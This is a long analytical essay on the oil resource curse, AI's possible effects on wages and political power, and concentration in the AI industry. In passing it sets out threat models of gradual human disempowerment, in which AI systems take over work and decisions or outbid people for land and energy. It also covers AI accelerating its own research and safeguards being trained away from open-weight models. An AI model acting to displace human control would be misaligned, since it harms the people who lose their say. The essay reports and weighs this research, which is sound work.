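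Such comparisons between countries could mislead, because bad government may itself cause dependence on oil. A badly governed country may export little else because nobody dares to invest in other industries. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether relying more on oil and minerals made each one less democratic than it would otherwise likely have been. They found no such effect in the long run, and some of their results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

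Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that treating this long period as a whole misses a change in who received the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, just as prices soared. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data to allow for this change, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. The reply is convincing because the theory concerns income that reaches the ruler, though choosing a break point after seeing the data makes it easier to find a result.

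Oil discoveries provide another test, because they depend partly on geology and luck. In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), Kevin Tsui estimated that discovering 100 billion barrels leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its expected path after three decades. Iraq had roughly that much oil, but few countries have ever found as much.

Most of the evidence now supports a narrower claim than the original one, which is that oil income has helped existing autocracies survive, at least since the 1970s. There is much less evidence that it brings down established democracies. Its effect also varies by region. In *Crude Democracy* (2008), Thad Dunning argues that oil helped democracy in Venezuela and some other unequal countries because governments could pay for public services without taxing the rich, who then had less reason to support a coup. The same logic applies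 to the landowners' choice, since democracy costs an elite less when the money comes from elsewhere.

### Norway

Norway found its first large oil field in 1969. By then its parliament had controlled the government since 1884, all men had been able to vote since 1898 and women since 1913. The country also had strong unions, honest officials and a working tax system. Politicians who wanted to keep the oil money for themselves would first have had to overcome these institutions.

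The Norwegian state taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns most of the largest producer. In 1990 parliament created a fund to invest the government's oil income abroad, and by 2025 the fund was worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Since 2001, parliament has supported a guideline that governments should on average spend only the fund's expected return, now estimated at 3% a year. Governments can break this guideline, but they have to do so publicly and then face an election.

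Norway's case alone cannot prove that the order of events made the difference, because the country was also small, peaceful and already fairly rich. But its experience fits the finding that oil mainly helps rulers who are already hard to remove. The fund pays for about a quarter of the national budget, so Norwegian governments still depend on taxpayers for most of the rest.

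## What happens to wages and political influence if AI replaces labour

Most income in rich countries still goes to people for their work. In the United States, workers' share of national income, called the labour share, has stayed near 60% for over a century. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings and software. Tractors, telephones and computers took over many jobs during that time, but people moved into new ones. AI might lower the labour share because it could do the new jobs too. Owners of capital might then collect nearly all income, and governments might no longer need most people as workers or taxpayers.

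### A formula for dividing income

Economists often describe production with this formula:

Y = (a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight of capital in production. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily capital can replace labour. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, s is about 2. If they use only 5% more, s is about 0.5.

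In a competitive market, each unit of capital or labour earns what the last unit adds to output. For capital this is a × K^(r−1) × Y^(1−r), and for labour it is (1 − a) × L^(r−1) × Y^(1−r). Multiplying the first by K and the second by L gives the total income of each. Dividing one total by the other removes Y:

capital income ÷ labour income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

Suppose a is 0.4 and each worker starts with one unit of capital, so capital receives 40% of income. Capital per worker then rises to 100 units. If s is 2, the exponent is ½ and the last term is 10, so owners receive 6.7 times as much as workers. If s is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and owners receive less than a hundredth of what workers do. The table assumes each worker initially produces $1,000.

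| | Start | 100 times the capital, s = 0.5 | 100 times the capital, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | $1,000 | $1,656 | $21,160 |
| Wage | $600 | $1,645 | $2,760 |
| Capital income per worker | $400 | $11 | $18,400 |
| Capital's share | 40% | 0.7% | 87% |

When s is low, there are soon too few people to operate extra machines, so those machines become nearly worthless and workers receive almost all the gains. When s is high, machines stay useful however many there are.

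Wages rise in both cases, and they rise more when s is 2, even though the labour share falls to 13%. A falling labour share therefore doesn't have to make workers poorer. But AI could also raise a by letting capital do tasks that only people could do before. If a rose from 0.4 to 0.8 before anyone built more machines, the wage would drop from $600 to $200.

The path of wages depends on which effect is stronger at each stage. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages plummet as automation nears completion. In another version, automation advances quickly and then stalls, and wages fall sharply but later recover. The paper also quotes the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level before 2045.

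### Estimates of s, and why AI might change it

Most estimates put s below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. The review consistently found that capital was not a close substitute for labour in the United States. The economist Kevin Hassett, in *Piketty's Capital in the 21st Century*, put the typical estimate near 0.6 and the figure for equipment alone between 0.5 and 1.

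These estimates were central to the argument over Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which held that inequality tends to grow as the rich accumulate capital. This claim requires s to be above 1. In *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, Rognlie (2014) objected that Piketty also had to allow for wear and tear, which makes the relevant value of s even lower. For example, if machines earn 12% of their value a year and lose 8% to wear, their owner keeps 4%. If earnings fall to 10%, the owner keeps only 2%, half as much as before.

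In remarks quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, Piketty answered that an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (s) slightly above 1 would be enough to explain the rise in capital's share in recent decades. However, he thought weaker unions and globalisation were more plausible explanations.

Estimates from the past may be a poor guide to AI, because every machine so far has needed people somewhere. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell pointed out that about half the value of American computers and electronics still goes to labour, counting the whole supply chain. If AI and robots could mine the ore, design the chips and run the factories, extra capital would no longer require extra workers, a change that no study of the years up to 2017 could have measured.

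### Would wealth concentrate without limit?

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They assume full automation, meaning that machines can produce every good or a close substitute for it and that capital is abundant. Capital's share of income then approaches 100%, so the distribution of income comes to depend on who owns capital.

Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and at least 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation.

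On this argument, the wealth gap would keep widening, because rich people save a larger part of their income and can invest in private companies that most people cannot buy into. If large fortunes grew by 10% a year and small savings by 8%, a fortune that started 100 times as large as someone's savings would be more than 600 times as large after a century. In the past, accumulation by the rich raised wages and lowered the return on capital, which limited the gap. Full automation would end this effect. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, importing machines that make their workers more productive.

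Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global, because owners could otherwise build their next robot factory wherever taxes were lowest.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied that capital's share of income is much more likely to rise than to reach 100%. Unless machines can perfectly replace people in every task, a 100% share requires capital to grow forever, and people will keep investing only while it is profitable. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better hardware replaces it, and savers want a 3% return on top, each new machine has to earn 33% of its price a year, however many machines already exist. If new machines earn less than that, capital stops growing, perhaps when its share is 70% or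 80%.

This is a good objection to the claim that the richest would eventually own almost everything. It is a weaker objection to the worry about power, because even a fall in labour's share of income from 60% to 20% would change whom governments depend on.

Albrecht's second objection is that a tax on capital can hurt workers. Suppose the economy in the last column of the table has stopped growing because capital there earns exactly the return that savers demand. A 10% tax on capital income makes savers invest less until capital is scarce enough to restore their after-tax return. By the formula, and ignoring depreciation, capital falls from 100 units per worker to 29, and the wage falls from $2,760 to $1,656. The tax raises only $596 per worker, so workers are worse off even if they receive all of it.

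This result relies on the extreme assumption that savers would never accept a lower return. The result also matters less to people who have no wages left to lose. Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would slow growth, but think it would still be worthwhile. They later added that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would avoid discouraging saving but would not stop capital ownership from concentrating.

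### Will people still pay for human work?

People may still want a human singer or nurse even if a machine can do the job. Trammell examined this possibility in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Suppose machine-made goods can give someone at most 10 points of enjoyment and human work at most 1. Even this weak taste for human work could push the labour share towards 100%. Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, doubling them adds almost no enjoyment, so they spend their extra money on human work, such as concerts.

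Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall, mainly because machines will supply new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones. People invented cars and phones, whereas an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that they would tire of extra horses and yurts and spend everything on singers. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of the American economy, even counting the machines and buildings they use. Human services also take time to consume, so people could choose a very good machine-made alternative even if the human one were free.

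Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, is more open to the idea that human work will keep its value. He told Patel that performers are the wrong example, and that a machine might do all of a doctor's paperwork and analysis while patients still pay for a person to explain the diagnosis.

In an experiment by Imas and his colleagues, people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they bid much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned there would be 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell a lot, while bids for the AI-made one did not change. This suggests that buyers wanted a connection with a particular artist, which is hard to supply on a large scale. But one experiment with art is weak evidence about nursing or teaching, and Imas stressed that nobody has collected the data on what people would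 pay to keep a human involved.

Lasting demand for human work would protect total wages more than equality. If the remaining jobs went mostly to famous entertainers, labour's share of income could stay high while most people earned very little of it.

### What the employment figures show

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That is low by historical standards. In June, Imas noted that the share of people of prime working age with a job had been higher only around 2000.

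White-collar employment looks weaker. A report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

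Drago and Laine had predicted this pattern in April 2025. They expected firms to stop recruiting junior staff first, because that is easier than dismissing people, and then to cut more senior jobs as AI improved. But the decline began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms could have replaced many workers with AI, so something else must have started it. Interest rates had risen sharply, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. The report names AI only as a possible cause.

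Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off well over a million people in a typical month. The count leaves out people whom firms would have hired if not for AI, and it may include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. Goldman also estimated that building data centres had raised construction employment by 319,000 above its trend, although those jobs may end once the centres are built.

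Neither set of figures measures pay, which can fall while employment stays steady. Imas gave the example of telephone operators, whom automatic exchanges replaced over about 20 years from 1920. Most found other work, but at lower wages. National totals cannot show whether AI is now doing the same to office workers. A better test would compare workers in firms that adopted AI early with similar workers in firms that adopted it late.

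A fall in labour's share of income would be the most direct sign that income is shifting from workers to owners, but it is also hard to interpret. Trammell and Patel cite a capital share of up to 44% in American non-farm business, which is high by past standards. Imas replied that changes in accounting may explain the apparent fall in labour's share over recent decades.

### From lower dependence to lower influence

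Workers could lose bargaining power even while their wages rose. In the economy described by the table, a strike by every worker would at first cut output by 84%. With 100 times as much capital and s equal to 2, workers would earn more than four times as much, but the same strike would cut output by only 24%. If the government taxed all income at 30%, the share of its revenue that came from wages would fall from 60% to 13%. Both employers and the government would find it much easier to ignore workers.

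Drago and Laine call the political result the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that affects some oil states. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most paid work better and more cheaply than people.
2. Competition pushes firms to replace their workers, so profits and tax revenue come from AI.
3. Governments and companies invest in ordinary people mainly because those people make them money or can threaten their power.
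4. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons make such threats less credible.
5. Governments and companies therefore stop investing in people, who no longer have the means to make them change course.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which oil states only partly support. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use, wrongly lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty because the government does not need their labour. Drago and Laine themselves cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had long-serving autocrats and oil and gas income of a little over $8,000 per person. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

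Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's spent money on their people because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI would remove that fear. They therefore expect autocracies to neglect their people and think only democracies are likely to avoid the curse. Their argument depends on the fourth step, because if people could still threaten a government that did not need their work, it might spend money on them as Oman's did.

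Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the broader argument that even the owners of AI may lose control. They first claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people to run. For example, a café sells coffee to people who have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. People also influence these systems deliberately, such as by voting and boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues think these choices matter less than the systems' constant dependence on people.

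If AI took over both the work and the decisions, firms and governments would depend less on people. A firm that required human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that kept human officers in charge of its defence might fear falling behind. These pressures could shift power away from most people without anyone planning to seize it. Changes in one part of society would also affect the others. For example, companies that grew rich from AI could pay for lobbying and advertising that made further automation easier.

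Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment requires much stronger assumptions, because it happens only if AI systems or their owners keep competing for resources without regard for the people who lose them.

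*Why do we need social singularity?*, by the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), objects that this account includes the pressures that speed up the process but leaves out those that would slow it down. Jedlička argues that people who lose status tend to organise, and that a society would be unlikely to slide towards disaster without serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but argue that companies and governments would be increasingly able to overcome it. Jedlička's criticism is fair as a point about prediction, because past technologies provoked unions, riots and new laws. But those movements could often stop production, and protesters whose labour is no longer needed would have to find another way to apply pressure.

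### Voting without economic power

People would still have the vote after losing their jobs to AI. Pensioners do little paid work but still receive a lot from governments because they vote. Trammell and Patel even expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts, since governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work.

Whether democracy would last is harder to say. In the earlier example of 10 landowners and 90 workers, democracy cost each landowner 540 over ten years. If taking the vote away would provoke a general strike that cost each of them 600, they would leave it alone. If machines did the work, the strike would cost them nothing, and only laws, armed resistance or their own principles would restrain them. Automation would therefore remove one of the elites' reasons to keep elections, but that doesn't mean they would try to end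 them.

Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some power because AI could make it easier for individuals to do great damage, for example with engineered viruses. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment on their essay that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. A government that feared such attacks would also have a reason to watch and confine its citizens. The reply is persuasive, and a political system that relied on the threat of plague would be dangerous even if it did preserve some of people's power.

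Falling prices could protect living standards even if wages fall. Suppose a woman earns 100 a month and spends half on rent and half on other goods. If her wage halves but AI makes the other goods 90% cheaper, she needs 50 for rent and 5 for the same goods, so she is only 5 short. But if rents rose because data centres and solar farms competed for the land, she could be much worse off. Trammell and Patel think land will stay cheap for a long time outside the most desirable places, since natural resources now earn only about 5% of world income. Whether or not rents rise, cheaper goods would not restore her bargaining power.

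### Taxing the owners of AI

If most people had no wages, their living standards would depend on whether the government taxed capital and shared the proceeds, perhaps through a public wealth fund. A functioning democracy seems unlikely to let most of its voters starve in an economy many times richer than today's. A more likely problem is that capital would move to countries with lower taxes. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, so governments would have to rely much more on income that is easy to move.

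Faster growth makes it easier for investors to shift capital between countries. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its taxes. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all the returns into the lower-tax country, the holding there takes about a decade to become twice as large as the other. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes less than a year. With growth that fast, a small tax haven could become powerful enough to resist sanctions from the countries whose tax revenue it had taken.

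*Position* argues that governments should therefore pass taxes on AI early, while they still depend on their citizens. That could help, because a tax that funds payments to millions of people is hard to repeal. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution changes the relationship between citizens and the state. Taxpayers can withhold something the government needs, whereas people who live on government payments can lose their income if they displease it. The government may in turn depend on the companies that pay the taxes. If three AI companies supplied most of its revenue, each could demand favours by threatening to build its next data centre abroad.

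## How concentrated the AI industry is, and whether competition will last

A government that relied on taxes from AI could bargain more easily with thirty companies than with three. Several companies sell very capable models, but a single firm controls some of the steps needed to make the chips those models run on. Whether competition lasts depends largely on how fast rivals can copy the best models, and on whether AI helps its leading developers pull further ahead.

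### Concentration along the supply chain

Nvidia and other companies design AI chips. Factories, mostly in Taiwan, print the circuits on silicon and connect them to fast memory. Cloud companies put the finished chips in data centres and rent them out. AI developers use the chips to train and run models, and many firms build applications on those models.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared these steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four firms with equal shares score 4 × 25² = 2,500. American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

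| Step | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Software for designing chips | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| AI chips | Nvidia, about 86% | At least 7,400 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Joining chips to memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Fast memory | Largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of AI models | Largest firm, 19% | 1,149 |

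The index for AI chips is a minimum because it is calculated here from Nvidia's share alone. Newer figures show that the cloud market is concentrated but that shares are still changing. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 67%. By the third quarter, Google had gained three percentage points in a year, Amazon had lost three, and Anthropic and SpaceX had entered the top ten for the first time (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026).

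The low figure for models is less reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many models. Its data leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly, and the service suits customers who like to switch between models, so the figure probably understates the largest companies' share.

Companies publish user numbers for AI applications instead of market shares. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by October, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Many people may use both. Google also owns a search engine, a phone operating system and a cloud business, so it can show its own AI to people who never chose it. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that a cloud company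 could favour its own models over those of rivals that rent its chips.

Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a customer can choose among a dozen models and still depend on the same few suppliers.

### Why large companies have an advantage

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. AI looks like one because training a model costs the same however many people use it. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives rough figures for OpenAI: perhaps $1 billion to train a leading model, $5 billion a year to run it, and 900 million users. A smaller company with the same training costs would spend much more per user.

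| Users | Training cost per user | Running cost per user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 million | $1.11 | $5.56 | $6.67 |
| 90 million | $11.11 | $5.56 | $16.67 |
| 9 million | $111.11 | $5.56 | $116.67 |

OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, or $14.44 per user. At that rate, a company would break even with about 112 million users, so a market of 900 million users would have room for eight companies. If training cost $10 billion and nothing else changed, a company would need 1.1 billion users, and the market couldn't support even one. The number of companies the market can support therefore depends on the cost of training relative to the size of the market, a view Goldstein and Salib share.

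By the textbook definition, though, Goldstein and Salib's own figures describe a natural monopoly. One company could serve all 900 million people for $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion between them. They answer that high fixed costs alone don't create a natural monopoly, because once one firm's factory is full, a second firm can build the next one. The comparison with factories is weak, because an AI company that runs out of capacity can run copies of its existing model on more chips, whereas a new rival needs both chips and a model of its own. Their better argument is that an extra $1 billion for a second model is a small price for competition in a market this large. But $1 billion is only a rough guess at the cost of one model. A developer also pays for researchers, failed experiments and the next model, so the real market probably has room for fewer than eight companies.

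Scarce computing power also helps companies that are already rich. They can reserve chips years in advance, train better models, attract more customers and spend the revenue on more chips. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But the shortage can also send customers to smaller firms, because a leader without enough chips has to turn some away or raise its prices.

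Data from users matters less than many people expected. Social networks become more useful as more people join them, and some economists thought AI would work similarly, because more users would provide more training data, which would improve the model. But developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Goldstein and Salib conclude that having good problems matters more than having many users. They acknowledge that this could change for practical jobs such as an electrician's, where a model might have to learn by watching people work.

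### AI that speeds up AI research

A company whose AI helps it build better AI could turn a small lead into a large one. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

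Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

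Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. If so, part of Anthropic's lead is knowledge that rivals could use as soon as it leaked.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' own work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

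Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much work. Cotra's range is four to nine times as much work, or perhaps ten by now because researchers have already made the easiest discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. All these figures depend on a very simple model of research, but they suggest that a rival without such AI could not easily keep up by hiring more people.

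The leading companies could pull ahead because they do their research with models that nobody else can use, so other developers may not gain the same speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is hard to see in Anthropic's public models and becomes clear only when its internal ones are included. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than any they sell.

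Rivals and governments may also be late to learn that a company has taken the lead. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

### Falling prices and copying

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost fell much faster on one PhD-level science test, where the price of scoring 75% dropped from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

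Cheap AI gives more people the power to do things, but no say over the companies that supply it. A firm that pays a thirteenth of last year's price can still lose access at short notice. Its position improves only if it can switch suppliers, so it matters how easily new developers can catch up.

Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why catching up is cheap. Better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months, so a model that cost $1 billion would cost $125 million two years later. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a company that spends a tenth as much as the leader may end up only a little behind. Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released a model in late 2024 that outperformed GPT-4. DeepSeek reported a training cost of just over $5 million, while GPT-4 had cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. Neither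 figure includes the cost of earlier research.

Followers can also learn from the leader's product through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers independently. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

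Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an American official who said the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could widen the gap by keeping their best models to themselves, because nobody can distil a model without access to its answers.

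Open-weight models are the strongest check on the leaders' prices, because a customer can run one without the developer's permission. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

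These lags exclude the models that companies keep for internal use, so the full gap is larger. Each month of lag also represents more progress than it used to. If progress has doubled in speed over the past two years, a developer three months behind today is as far behind as one that was six months behind then.

### Will one company pull ahead?

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. They later argued that large developers benefit from spreading the cost of computing power, data and talent over many users and products. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman argue that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or close to it.

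Goldstein and Salib reply that these analyses all predate reinforcement learning becoming the main way to improve models, and DeepSeek showing how cheaply a follower could catch up. They add that people may pay for several models with different strengths, and that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google even though Google had more money and had invented the design behind modern language models. The market has so far supported their view. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* also notes that no durable monopoly has emerged despite several years of predictions.

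Even a few competitors can make a large difference to customers. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) uses a standard model in which market power is proportional to 1 divided by the number of firms, assuming they are equal in size. That fraction falls from 1 to 0.25 when four firms replace a monopoly, but only from 0.1 to 0.04 when ten firms become twenty-five. By this measure, the four or so companies at the frontier provide most of the benefit of competition.

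Competition can keep AI companies' profits low without removing their power over people. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep only 1% as profit. They acknowledge that these companies would still be immensely powerful. A company with thin margins can still decide what its models refuse to do and whom it cuts off, and four companies can agree on these decisions much more easily than forty can.

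The argument that followers can catch up cheaply also doesn't account for AI that speeds up research. Goldstein and Salib assume that methods spread and that leaders sell their best models, but METR's findings cast doubt on both assumptions.

The best test would be to track how long followers take to match the leaders' internal models. If the leader advances twice as fast as a follower that is three months behind, then a year later the follower will reach the level the leader passed nine months earlier. If the lag grew by about six months a year like this, it would be strong evidence for Vipra and Korinek's view. If it stayed at a few months while research accelerated, and new companies kept reaching the frontier, Goldstein and Salib would be right. Counting the companies that sell good models today can't settle the question, because a lead in internal models might not be visible in the market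 until it was very large.

### What a crash would do

Competition could also end if funding runs out. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) argues that a crash like those that followed railway booms could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The AI industry could become more concentrated without anyone building a better model if several developers went bankrupt and richer companies bought their data centres at a discount. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion to build a data centre, then goes bankrupt after its investors lose confidence. The data centre would still work, and a company with profits from advertising or online shopping might buy it for $3 billion. That company could then charge less than any surviving rival that still had to repay the full cost of its own chips.

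A crash could help newcomers too, because they could rent the same chips for less, and open-weight models would remain available even if their developers failed. Companies with other sources of profit would probably gain more, since investors who have just lost money on AI are unlikely to fund new AI start-ups.

### Computing power by country

China and the United States produce most of the world's leading models. Of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu counted for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. The two countries are much less equal in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

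One site can't show a whole country's capacity, but the main cause, a shortage of chips, applies across China. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Its best ones also use more energy for the same work, but that matters less because China has plenty of electricity. The shortage may be easing a little. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

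Chinese developers stay close behind the leaders with few chips, which supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that following the leaders is cheap, but using a model on a large scale is still expensive. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, it can run roughly ten times as many copies to write software, do research or search for flaws in the other's networks.

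Each side can also cut off something the other needs. The United States and its partners control the most advanced chip factories and the machines inside them. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Such a ban is dangerous more because it cuts off supply than because it raises prices. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise would add only 0.9% to that cost, but a factory without gallium could not make the chip. Akimitsu found that such dependence comes mainly from where countries built refineries rather than from geology, so other governments could reduce it by paying for new refineries.

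### The dispute over open weights

Publishing a model's weights reduces its developer's power over users. The developer can't read what people who run their own copy type into it, raise its price or cut them off. Independent researchers can examine the model, and small countries and firms can adapt it to their own languages and needs.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses control over harmful uses. It can't cut off a criminal who has downloaded the model, as it could cut off someone using its website, and users can train away many of the safeguards. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity, anyone can download hacking abilities that only a few companies offered about half a year earlier.

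That delay helps if defenders get the stronger closed models first and fix their software in time. It does little for a hospital that rarely updates its computers, and less against biological weapons, because software updates can't protect people from pathogens. The case for open weights is therefore stronger for models whose abilities help defenders at least as much as attackers, and a developer could decide model by model whether to publish the weights.

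Some critics of open models object mainly to who provides them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report in which the Republican chairs of two congressional committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American firms that use Chinese models. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work, but they also wanted the United States to build more open models of its own.

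Releasing a model's weights does not distribute the chips needed to run it. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimated that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their own models as members of the public do. The number is a loose guess, but even if the ratio were much smaller, a developer would still be running thousands of copies of its model while someone who downloaded it ran one.

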